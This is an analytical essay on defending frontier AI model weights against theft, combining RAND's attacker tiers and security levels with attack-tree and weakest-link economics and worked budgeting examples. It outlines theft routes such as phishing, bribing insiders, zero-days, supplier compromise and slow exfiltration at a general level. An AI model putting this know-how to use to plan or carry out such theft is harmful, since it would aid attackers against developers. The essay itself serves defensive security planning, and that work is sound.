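# Weakest links, attacker substitution and diminishing returns in layered security spending

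## What a thief of AI model weights must do, and what security money buys

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model while software gradually adjusts the weights until the model does its task well. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence* (2024) likens them to dials that set how strongly the model connects one thing with another. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer has them as a set of files. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, these files run to terabytes. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer.

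Producing the weights is the expensive part. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. These figures are now old, but the gap between them explains why the weights are worth stealing. A thief gets the result of all the data, computing and research that went into training without paying for any of it. The thief still needs computers to run the model on, and also the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and an attacker may be able to work it out from them.

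A thief who copies the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers usually reach a frontier model through an online service, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The developer can do none of this with a copy on the thief's own machines, which is why weight theft worries people who have no stake in the developer's profits. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, listed the unauthorised removal of weights first among critical safety incidents in the rules it proposed for AI developers in June 2026. A company also can't cancel stolen weights as it can a stolen password. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently.

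### Getting in, reaching the weights, getting out

Any theft of weights has three steps. First, the thief needs a foothold in the developer's systems or buildings, such as a working login, a job at the company, or a laptop that an outsider secretly controls. Footholds can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

Next the thief has to reach the weights. At a careful developer, most accounts and machines cannot read them, so the thief must use the first one compromised to get into one that can. The weights may be stored in several places at once, which helps the thief. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the service it sells to the public, and copies that run on another organisation's premises.

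The thief must then get the weights out. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights are far too large for that, and their size helps the defender. At one megabyte per second, sending out a single terabyte takes eleven and a half days, and somebody may notice in that time.

A thief might send an engineer a fake login page, collect the password, sign in as the engineer, work up to a server that holds the weights, and send the files out disguised as ordinary traffic. This is a *route*, a complete way of carrying out the theft, from first access to leaving with the asset. The developer could respond by giving every engineer a hardware security key, a small device without which the password is useless. The key is a *layer*, a control that the thief must get past in addition to the others on the same route. The key makes this route harder, but the thief could instead bribe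 an engineer. The bribed engineer already has a key, so the new layer adds nothing on that route.

Each route to the weights takes money, time and staff. The attacker spends the money on bribes, equipment and outside expertise. While the theft is under way, the developer may release a better model, which would make the stolen one less valuable. The staff could otherwise be working on another target.

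A fourth cost is the tools that an attack uses up. The standard example is the *zero-day*, a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the wider security community has yet found or fixed. An attacker can use one against many targets, but every use risks revealing it, and once the vendor repairs the flaw, the attacker may lose it everywhere. The last cost is the risk of exposure, which could mean prison for a criminal, a diplomatic row for a state, or the loss of a foothold that took a year to build. The *cost of theft* is the total of all these costs for the attacker's least costly workable route.

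Defined this way, it differs from one attacker to another. Security people often price an attack by adding up the cost of its parts. RAND cites an estimate that a flaw allowing an attacker to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but warns that this kind of pricing is misleading when the attacker is a state. A state agency that already has a stock of flaws and the staff to use them has spent most of the money, so one more operation costs it far less than the full price. The same controls can therefore be much more expensive for a criminal gang to defeat than for an intelligence service.

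### RAND's vectors, tiers and levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. For that study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 *attack vectors* in nine categories. It included a vector if it could find a real case of its use, if several experts testified to cases that are not public, or if most of those who commented thought the technique was new but likely. The vectors include using exposed login credentials, finding and exploiting a zero-day, bribing staff, compromising a supplier of the developer's services or equipment, eavesdropping, armed break-in and military takeover.

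RAND then sorted attackers into five tiers of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, and defined five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. Each level is a set of protections meant to stop attackers in the tier with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Attacker tier | Roughly comparable operation | Budget for it | Matching level | Some of what the level adds |
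| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 | Hardware security keys, weights kept only on servers |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million | SL3 | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent security layers |
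| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, with state resources built up over decades | Up to $1 billion | SL5 | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

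The budget grows unevenly between tiers, rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND calls the tiers thresholds along a continuum, and many real attackers must fall between them. OC3 is an odd mixture, since it groups a disgruntled researcher who has little money but a great deal of access with a gang that has plenty of money but little access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The bribed engineer from the earlier example also belongs in OC3, because RAND notes that SL2, the level that introduces hardware keys, does not cover insiders at all.

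RAND's experts also scored each attack vector for each attacker tier, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent), against an average technology company with only basic, SL1-type protection. Exposed credentials score 3 even for amateurs. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs and 4 for the OC3 tier. For a top-priority state operation, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5. Nine vectors score 1 for every tier below the two state tiers and more than 1 for at least one state tier, though RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.

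RAND describes these scores as a rough centre of mass of the experts' opinions. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about states. RAND also suspects that the scores are too low, because most sophisticated operations never become public.

Even so, the scores help explain why RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack "does not protect an organization from others". At the OC3 tier, 13 vectors score 4 or 5, and they come from six categories. If a developer could block the whole category of stolen credentials, ten of the 13 would remain, including zero-days, bribery, extortion and compromised suppliers. A single gang may not be capable of all ten, since RAND scored each vector by the attacker in the tier who is best at it, but a gang needs only one that works. RAND likewise argues that spending more to keep hostile code off the machines does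 not make up for a gap in physical security or in the handling of staff.

The study's summary goes further and states that in most cases vulnerability to *just one* vector can compromise an organisation. This fits poorly with the study's scoring, which counts a vector as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when several more steps remain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the framework to research secrets, is more careful and describes vectors as individual techniques that a real campaign will typically chain together. A vector is therefore usually one part of a route, and blocking it can be enough to block that route.

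The stronger claim holds best for attack vectors that are almost complete routes to the weights. One is bribing an engineer who can already read the weights. Another, RAND's example, is an extra copy of the weights on a less secure machine. A thief who finds that copy can ignore the protection around the main one, however good it is.

The levels have become common currency among people who follow the AI companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, for example, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy refers to SL4 by name. (Anthropic has a numbering of its own as well. The "ASL-3" of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a company standard that covers misuse of its models as well as theft of their weights, and is not the same thing as RAND's SL3.)

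The levels are only a coarse guide to spending, though. RAND generally assigned each measure against an attack vector to the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on that vector, then adjusted each level's set of measures in discussion with the experts. RAND reports that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and in 2024 it judged SL5 not yet achievable.

The experts disagreed about how much protection the upper levels give. Some thought the SL3 package was enough to keep out every attacker, while others held that no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. They also found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a level than on which of those measures provide most of the protection. This second disagreement is a bigger problem for anyone dividing a budget, because a developer buys measures one at a time.

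### Another million dollars

Besides the money a developer spends on it directly, security delays product launches and imposes restrictions that slow staff down. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Competitors release new models every few months, so a month of delay may well cost more than the safeguards themselves.

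If a developer spends another million dollars on security, including the dollar value of delay and inconvenience, how much harder theft becomes depends on which routes the money protects as well as on the quality of what it buys. A million dollars is the whole budget of an OC3 operation and a thousandth of an OC5 budget, but no fixed rate converts the defender's spending into added costs for the attacker. If the money protects the cheapest route, the thief has to spend more or take another route, which may cost ten times as much or hardly any more. If it protects a route the thief was never going to take, theft costs the same as before. A developer can use RAND's levels to look up which package of measures should stop which tier of attacker, but not to find out how much any single purchase within the package adds.

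## When the weakest link sets the level of security, and when it does not

To work out what a single purchase adds, a developer first needs a rule that turns the costs of many steps and many routes into one cost of theft. A thief must complete every step on a route, so the costs of the steps add up. But a thief needs only one route, and will take the cheapest. In symbols,

*C* = min over all routes *r* of (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ),

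where *C* is the cost of theft and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the costs of the steps on route *r*. The cost of theft is therefore a minimum of sums, and the *weakest link* is the route with the smallest sum.

The weakest link here is always a whole attack route, whereas in everyday speech it is usually one weak control, such as a guessable password. If three strong controls stand behind that password, the route that starts with it may be among the most expensive for an attacker.

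Adding up the time, risk and expense of each step gives only an approximate total. Two steps take less time than their sum if different people can carry them out at once. The chances of escaping notice multiply, so a thief with a 90 percent chance of slipping past each of three independent alarms has about a 73 percent chance of slipping past all three. If one tool opens two layers, the thief pays for it only once.

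### The cheapest way into a safe

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) worked through this arithmetic for a safe. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, the ways to reach it below, and the ways to achieve each of those further down. Schneier's burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for the safe to be installed badly. To learn the combination, the burglar can find it written down or get it from the owner, for example by bribery, threats or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping requires the burglar both to listen in on a conversation and to get the owner to say the combination during it.

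A goal costs the burglar as much as its cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, and the sum of its branches if he needs them all. Filling in costs at the bottom of the tree and working upwards by these two rules gives the minimum of sums. Schneier's patent on the technique, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), already lists allocating a security budget among its uses.

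With Schneier's illustrative prices, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the safe's owner pays that person more, so that a successful bribe would now cost $80,000. The burglar would turn to threats instead, which cost $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs. Raising the cost of the bribe by $60,000 therefore makes the safe only $40,000 more expensive to open, and the last $20,000 added to the bribe has no effect. If the owner could also rule out threats, the cost of opening the safe would rise to $80,000 at most, because at that price the burglar would go back to the bribe.

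All of this applies to a burglar without special equipment. When Schneier marks each attack as possible or impossible, only bribery and cutting the safe open are possible. A burglar who already owns cutting equipment may never have considered a bribe, so the pay rise may not stop them. The minimum cost in the tree differs by attacker, as does the minimum cost of stealing weights.

Schneier also drew an attack tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. In 1999, users argued over whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit encryption keys. The choice hardly mattered in Schneier's tree, because a longer key only made the encryption harder to break, and recording the recipient's keystrokes was already much easier than breaking a key of either length.

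Drawing an attack tree takes imagination, and Schneier warns that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. A forgotten attack might be cheaper than all the listed ones, which would make the true cost of theft lower than the tree suggests. An omission can never make the true cost higher, so a developer who trusts an incomplete list will tend to think the weights are safer than they are.

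### Best shot, total effort and weakest target

Economists treat the weakest link as one of several ways that separate efforts can combine into a level of protection. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) compares three of them, which Jack Hirshleifer had analysed in 1983. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds a fourth, the weakest target.

| Rule | What decides the level of protection | As a city wall |
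| --- | --- | --- |
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | One wall, as strong as the combined work of its builders |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | One wall of uneven height, which the enemy crosses at the lowest point |
| Best shot | The largest effort | Several walls, of which only the highest matters |
| Weakest target | How each defender's effort compares with the others' | Several towns, of which raiders sack the one with the lowest wall |

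Stealing a named developer's weights combines two of these rules. Effort adds up along each route, as in total effort, and the thief picks the route with the lowest total, as in weakest link. Best shot suits a defender who wants to keep information available rather than secret. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a censorship-resistant network, where a document stays available as long as one computer that serves it survives. Each extra copy helps that defender but would hurt one who wants to keep the information secret, because it is another place to steal it from.

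The weakest-target rule fits a criminal who will take any victim. A gang that wants computers for sending spam takes the least protected ones it can find, and everyone with more than the minimum level of protection goes unharmed. Each potential victim therefore has a reason to be slightly better protected than the others. Grossklags and colleagues modelled this as a game and found that in almost all versions the players spend more on protection than would be best for the group.

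Being somewhat better protected than other companies can keep a developer safe from a criminal who will steal from whichever company is easiest, but it doesn't help against an attacker who wants that developer's weights in particular. Some attackers must fall in between. A state that wants a frontier model, and doesn't much care whose, has only a few possible targets, and each of those developers is partly relying on the others to be easier to steal from.

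The rules also lead parties to behave differently when they share the work of defence. In Varian's analysis, each party weighs what it gains from security against the cost of its own effort. If security depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain per dollar does all the work and the rest free-ride. If it depends on the weakest link, no party gains by doing more than the one that does least, so the party with the least to gain per dollar sets the level for everyone.

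Adding parties with different costs makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of security, who can do the work for everyone in a total-effort system. It is also more likely to include someone with a very high cost, whose effort limits the security of a weakest-link system. Varian finds that when all parties are identical, their number does not affect how much effort they choose in a weakest-link system.

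This matters for model weights because the developer is often not the only one holding them, and a thief can use any copy. A partner that runs a copy would probably lose much less from a leak than the developer would, so it has less reason to pay for security.

### What a compulsory minimum did in a simulation

In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2025), Hastings and Sethumadhavan asked whether companies that share an environment with criminals can be left to choose their own security spending. They simulated 5,000 defenders, 50 ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment) and 200 insurers. They took many of the starting values from industry data, including defenders' wealth, ransom sizes and the share of attacks that companies stop.

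In the simulation, a defender's security is its chance of stopping an attack, which rises with spending but with diminishing returns. Under the formula Hastings and Sethumadhavan chose, a defender starting from nothing gets a 28 percent chance by spending 1 percent of its wealth, about 52 percent by spending 2 percent, and about 84 percent by spending 4 percent. A third of the money goes into equipment that keeps some of its value in later rounds, and the rest must be spent again each round.

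In each round, a defender does nothing, buys insurance, or invests the optimal amount, whichever has the lowest expected loss. Each gang then draws 100 defenders at random and attacks those it can afford to attack and expects to profit from. Attacks on rich or well-protected defenders cost more. A defender who fails to stop an attack pays the ransom and recovery costs.

When the defenders chose how much to spend on security, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Most of them spent nothing on it in the early rounds, and average protection fell almost to zero. By the time they began to invest more, the gangs had grown rich. Requiring defenders to spend at least 1 percent of their wealth on security each round did not save them either, though most of the money then went to security instead of ransoms.

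With a 2 percent minimum, the average chance of stopping an attack passed 70 percent by about the tenth round, compared with around 600 rounds under the 1 percent rule. The gangs had not had time to grow rich enough to afford attacks on such well-protected defenders, so the attacks stopped. The defenders kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than under the 1 percent rule. Higher minimums also ended the attacks, but wasted money. Hastings and Sethumadhavan put actual security spending at about 1 percent of resources a year, half of what worked in the simulation.

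They conclude that security is a weakest-link game, and note that they did not write this into the rules. It emerged because the gangs robbed weak defenders until they could afford to attack strong ones. An intelligence service already has money and does not need to rob weak companies first, so we can learn little from this mechanism about the most capable thieves of weights.

There are other reasons for caution. Each defender in Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation looks only one round ahead and estimates its risk from the share of defenders hit in the previous round, although the paper describes the defenders' choices as perfect. Defenders who planned further ahead might have done better without any rule. The simulated economy also produces no new wealth. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let defenders' wealth grow by 1 percent or more per round, the defenders outgrew their losses even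 though their protection fell to zero. The 2 percent figure is specific to the simulation, so a developer should not use it to set a budget.

The simulation also does not cover partners and suppliers who share a secret, because one simulated defender's breach never exposes another. Any lesson for them is an inference, though a fairly strong one. The simulated gangs needed hundreds of rounds to turn weak defenders' money into attacks on strong ones, whereas a thief who copies weights from a careless partner immediately has what the developer was protecting. If the thief knows about the partner and can reach its copy, the developer gains no protection against that thief by spending more to secure its own servers beyond the partner's level.

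The natural remedy is a common minimum level of security, and Varian's analysis of liability supports it. In a weakest-link system, a standard of due care can lead everyone to the best level of effort if those who fall short of it have to pay for the failure. Making one party pay whenever the system fails does not generally achieve this. A developer could write a standard of due care into its contract with every organisation that holds a copy of the weights, and check that they meet it.

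### What the weakest-link argument assumes

The argument that the cheapest route alone sets the cost of theft has four premises:

- The attacker wants this asset and will not settle for another.
- The attacker can find the cheapest route.
- The attacker can switch routes at little cost.
- The routes are separate, so that making one dearer leaves the others as they were.

If all four premises hold, spending on any route other than the cheapest does not change the cost of theft. But each premise can fail, and then such spending may have some value. An attacker who would settle for another company's secrets may go elsewhere once this company's become more expensive to steal. One who cannot tell which route is cheapest will sometimes try an expensive one, so raising the cost of the expensive routes raises the attacker's average cost. A spy who has spent a year cultivating an employee will not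 abandon that route at the first obstacle. And a control shared by many routes raises the cost of all of them.

Some people go further and argue that a defender who leaves any route open might as well have done nothing. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, connects this view with the textbook Principle of Easiest Penetration, under which defenders should expect an intruder to use any available means. Herley argues that if a defender has to block every attack to be safe at all, then almost every individual security measure is worthless, and nobody can say which of two threats deserves more money.

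The minimum of sums does not have this consequence. Discouraging the bribe was worth $40,000 to the owner of Schneier's safe, even though other ways in remained open. Herley's objection applies to treating security as all or nothing, but not to the claim that routes have prices and attackers prefer cheaper ones.

### Weak links that nobody attacks

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) poses a more serious challenge to the premises about what attackers want, know and can switch to. Two billion people used the Internet at the time, and most ignored most of the security advice they received. In a survey the paper cites, 90 percent of respondents reused passwords across accounts, and about 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts were hijacked at under 5 percent a year. If attackers reliably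 found and used everyone's weakest link, far more people would have been robbed.

Florêncio and Herley's explanation is that most Internet criminals attack in bulk. Spamming 350 million people might cost $100, but that does not mean that one dollar will reach 3.5 million. It pays to choose one method and use it on everybody, and the criminal's profit then depends on the average result. With *pᵢ* for the chance that the method works on user *i*, *Gᵢ* for what the criminal gains if it does, and *C*(*N*) for the cost of reaching *N* users, the criminal looks for the method that maximises

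(*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*(*N*), with *n* = *N*.

Each user who takes some care slightly reduces the total that criminals earn from an attack method, so users together have something close to a total-effort defence. If enough users take care, the method loses money and criminals stop using it, which also protects the users who took no care.

Their example is a bank account that holds $100 and has the owner's dog's name as its password. Suppose that 1 percent of customers use their dog's name, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent, and that it can find the bank username for 1 percent. The method then opens one account for every million people attacked. If 100 criminals use it, they all get into the same account and have to share the $100, so each can expect about one dollar per million people attacked.

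A bulk attacker of this kind does not want any particular person's money, so the premise about wanting this asset fails. The premise about finding the cheapest route is also doubtful, because the criminal cannot see from outside who has a weak password. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the criminal must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14 times as common among women who have cancer as among women who do not, even after decades of work with millions of cases to learn from.

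Switching methods is expensive for the bulk attacker too. A criminal who runs one method against millions of people keeps the cost per victim low by treating them all alike, and cannot afford to study each person and pick a different method where the first one fails.

However, one of Florêncio and Herley's own cases is an example of attacker substitution, in which thieves move to a less protected card of equal value. Researchers had found a way to use a European payment card in a shop without knowing its PIN. Florêncio and Herley argue that thieves did not need this method, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked PIN protection. Their paper gives good reason to think that many weak links go unused, but much less reason to think that attackers won't switch to an easier target when one is available.

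### The patient attacker with one target

Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude from their argument attackers who are after one particular victim, attackers with motives other than money, and "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled intruders who work on a chosen target over a long period. They say that an attacker who is after one person looks for the method with the best chance of success for its cost against that person, which is the person's weakest link. Someone with such an enemy can "afford to neglect no defense".

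Most thieves of frontier weights would be attackers of this kind. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that targeting individuals is profitable only if value is visible and concentrated in a few people. Wealth among ordinary Internet users is concentrated enough, but a criminal often cannot tell from outside whose account is worth the effort. Frontier weights meet both conditions, because only a few companies have them and those companies are publicly known.

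A stolen model is also easier to use than a stolen bank password. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so a password thief needs accomplices to move the money on, and Herley reports that each accomplice can be used for only one or two transfers. Nobody can reverse the copying of a model file, and a state or a large company may already have the computers to run it.

So the premise that the attacker wants this asset looks sound for a state or a rival that has settled on one developer. Even then, the asset's value is limited. Varian adds an attacker to his model and finds that the outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of effort to the potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender needs to do only enough to keep deterring it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to put in as much effort as its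 resources allow.

The premise that attackers can find the easiest route is shakier. An attacker may know which company to rob without knowing which of its hundreds of systems and employees offers the easiest way to the weights. An outsider has to explore, and every probe takes time and risks discovery. A top-priority state operation (RAND's OC5) can explore a lot, while a gang with a few months will have to guess more. An insider may not need to explore at all, and Grossklags and colleagues remark that a disgruntled employee may easily work out how to do the most damage for the least effort.

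How easily an attacker can switch routes depends on the resources and skills it already has. A state agency with a stock of zero-days and officers who recruit informants can try one and then the other. A gang that only knows how to send fake login pages cannot quickly start bribing data-centre staff. For that gang, the minimum is taken over only the few routes it can use. If the developer closes those, the gang's cost of theft may rise sharply while a state's barely changes. How readily real attackers switch is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between gangs and states.

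Developers also face bulk attackers, because their employees receive the same mass-produced fake login pages as everyone else. These attackers may ignore a weak spot for years because, as Florêncio and Herley explain, it is too rare or too much trouble to find. Those years without an attack are poor evidence that the weak spot is safe, because a thief who wants the weights needs a method that works once, even if it would not work on the millions of people bulk attackers target.

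## What each extra dollar buys when the attacker can switch routes

The four premises of the weakest-link argument rarely all hold in full, but when they do, we can work out exactly what each dollar of defence buys.

### How the return falls

Write *xᵢ* for the money the developer spends on hardening route *i*, and *cᵢ*(*xᵢ*) for what the whole of that route then costs the thief. The cost of theft is still that of the cheapest route:

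*C* = min(*c*₁(*x*₁), *c*₂(*x*₂), …, *cₙ*(*xₙ*)).

The *marginal return* on defence is how much *C* rises when the developer spends one more dollar. A dollar spent on the cheapest route raises *C* by *cᵢ*′, the amount that a dollar of defence adds to the cost of that route, while a dollar spent on any other route leaves *C* unchanged. Once the cheapest route costs as much as the next one, hardening only one of the two does not raise *C*, because the thief can use the other.

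To get any further, the developer has to raise all the tied routes together. Adding one dollar to the cost of route *i* takes 1/*cᵢ*′ dollars of defence, so adding one dollar to the cost of *k* tied routes takes

1/*c*₁′ + 1/*c*₂′ + … + 1/*cₖ*′

dollars. The marginal return is one divided by this sum. Every route that joins the tie adds another term, so the return drops at each tie even if every single control works as well for the thousandth dollar as for the first. If the controls themselves have diminishing returns, the return also falls between ties.

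Each extra dollar buys much less when the attacker has many similar routes. Suppose 20 routes are tied as the cheapest, and each dollar spent defending a route adds a dollar to the attacker's cost of using it. An extra dollar spread evenly over all 20 raises the cost of theft by five cents.

### Four routes to the weights

Suppose a thief can reach the weights through stolen credentials, software exploits, an insider or a supplier. The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars.

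| Route | Cost to the thief at the start | What 1 of defence adds to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 |
| Software exploits | 3 | 1 |
| Insider | 5 | 0.5 |
| Supplier | 10 | 0.25 |

The defender should spend first on credentials, the thief's cheapest route. Spending 1 there raises the cost of theft from 1 to 3, a return of 2 per dollar. Credentials and exploits then cost the thief the same, so the defender has to strengthen both. Raising the cost of theft by another 1 takes 0.5 for credentials and 1 for exploits. Going from 3 to 5 therefore takes 3, and the return falls to 0.67 per dollar.

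Once the attacker's cost reaches 5, the insider route is tied with the other two as the cheapest. Each dollar spent defending it adds only fifty cents to the attacker's cost, so raising that cost by 1 takes 2 on this route and 3.5 across all three. Going from 5 to 10 therefore costs the developer 17.5. Beyond 10, the developer has to harden the supplier route as well.

| Cost of theft | Routes to harden | Price of raising it by 1 | Spending in this stage | Total so far | Return per dollar |
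| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | Credentials | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 | Credentials, exploits | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 to 10 | Credentials, exploits, insider | 3.5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 0.29 |
| Above 10 | All four | 7.5 | | | 0.13 |

The return falls fifteenfold from the first stage to the last, although no control in the example has diminishing returns of its own.

Raising the cost of theft to 10 takes 21.5, of which 4.5 goes to credentials, 7 to exploits and 10 to the insider route. Nearly half the money therefore goes to the route where each dollar adds the least of the three to the attacker's cost. A developer who always bought whatever added most to an attack's cost per dollar would put the whole 21.5 into credentials. Stealing the weights through credentials would then cost 44, but the thief would use a software exploit instead, which would cost only 3. Dividing the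 money equally among the four routes is much better. It raises the cost of theft to just under 7.7, the cost of the insider route, although the quarter spent on suppliers has no effect.

Ties also make it misleading to judge purchases one by one. Suppose credentials and exploits both cost the thief 3, and the developer's managers are considering two proposals, one to spend 1 on credentials and one to spend 2 on exploits. Neither would raise the cost of theft on its own, but together they would raise it to 5. Managers who approve only proposals that measurably help on their own would reject both.

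This analysis assumes that each control protects one route and that spending can harden every route. It does not apply to a control that protects all routes. If spending could not harden one of the routes, that route would limit how much security any budget could buy, because the attacker could switch to it.

### Spending as a share of the expected loss

A return below 1 is not by itself a reason to stop spending. In the third stage, each extra dollar the developer spends raises the thief's costs by only 29 cents, but the developer is spending to avoid a loss that may be enormous. To decide when to stop, it has to compare its spending with what it would otherwise lose.

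The standard model for this comparison comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). A firm loses a fixed sum if an attacker breaches its information. Multiplying that sum by the chance of an attack gives the potential loss, *L*. If the firm spends nothing more on security, an attack succeeds with probability *v*, so the expected loss is *vL*. If it spends *z* more, an attack succeeds with probability *S*(*z*, *v*), the security breach probability function. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar lowers this probability by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum brings it to zero.

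The firm gains [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, the reduction in its expected loss minus the money it spends. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb work this out for two families of breach function. One is *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β*, where *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds before any spending, *S* is the chance after spending *z*, and *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. Their illustrative values are *β* = 1, *α* = 0.00001 and a potential loss of $400,000. If any attack would succeed at first, the first dollar reduces the expected loss by $4. Spending $100,000 halves the chance of success, and the next dollar then saves only $1. The firm should therefore stop there, having spent a quarter of the original expected loss.

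The other family is *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), in which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With the same *α* and potential loss, the firm should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe enough, or above about 0.7, because spending would reduce the risk too little. Gordon and Loeb's example of the second case is the news that a firm wants to sell one of its business units. Such news can leak from so many sources that even mild protection may be too expensive. This is the problem of many tied routes, though their model has only one threat and does not represent it directly.

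Gordon and Loeb prove that, for both families of breach functions, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. This well-known result assumes that the firm already has basic security in place, so that new measures bring no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb also say that the model is not meant for national assets or for losses that could be catastrophic, which the theft of frontier weights might be. They left open whether the limit applies to other breach functions that meet their assumptions.

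Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending, 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, does not hold for every function that meets their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, but notes that they depart far from the original assumptions. One uses an S-shaped curve, on which the first dollars reduce risk only slightly and later ones reduce it more. Willemson's own counterexample starts from the function *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where *b* is the sum that removes the threat completely. As *k* approaches 2, the best amount to spend can approach half of the expected loss. Changing the far end of the curve, beyond what the firm would spend, makes the function fit all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions without changing the best amount.

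Dropping one smoothness condition on the curve as well allows *k* to approach 1 and the share to approach 100 percent. The curve is then almost straight, so each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk until none is left. If the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too.

The 37 percent limit holds if the breach function is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar cuts the remaining risk by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. Baryshnikov and Lelarge (*Coordination in Network Security Games*, 2012) proved this independently, according to Ebel and Mitra (*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, 2022). Willemson's curve breaks the condition because the percentage grows as the threat nears elimination. A developer would therefore have to know the shape of its own curve before relying on the 37 percent rule,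 and Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions matches any real case.

Willemson also notes that the model does not account for security spending making attacks more expensive, and that it is not obvious how the defender's spending affects the attacker's costs. The functions *cᵢ*(*xᵢ*) are one way to describe this relationship, and they can be combined with Gordon and Loeb's rule for when to stop spending.

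Suppose, in the four-route example, that the chance of a theft is 10 percent when theft costs the attacker 1, and falls by one percentage point for each further 1. This steady fall fits a group of possible thieves with different spending limits better than a single thief with a fixed budget. If a theft would cost the developer 500, each increase of 1 in the attacker's cost is worth 5 to the developer. A dollar of defence then saves $10 in the first stage, $3.33 in the second, $1.43 in the third and 67 cents in the fourth. The developer should therefore stop after the third stage, at a total of 21.5, because each dollar spent in the fourth saves less than a dollar.

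Its expected loss without any of this spending is 50, so the best budget is 43 percent of the expected loss, more than Gordon and Loeb's limit. The same budget is best for any loss between 350 and 750, because the return drops sharply when the supplier route joins the tie. Nobody knows what the theft of a frontier model would cost, but a developer in this position would not need a precise estimate.

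### An attacker who tries harder

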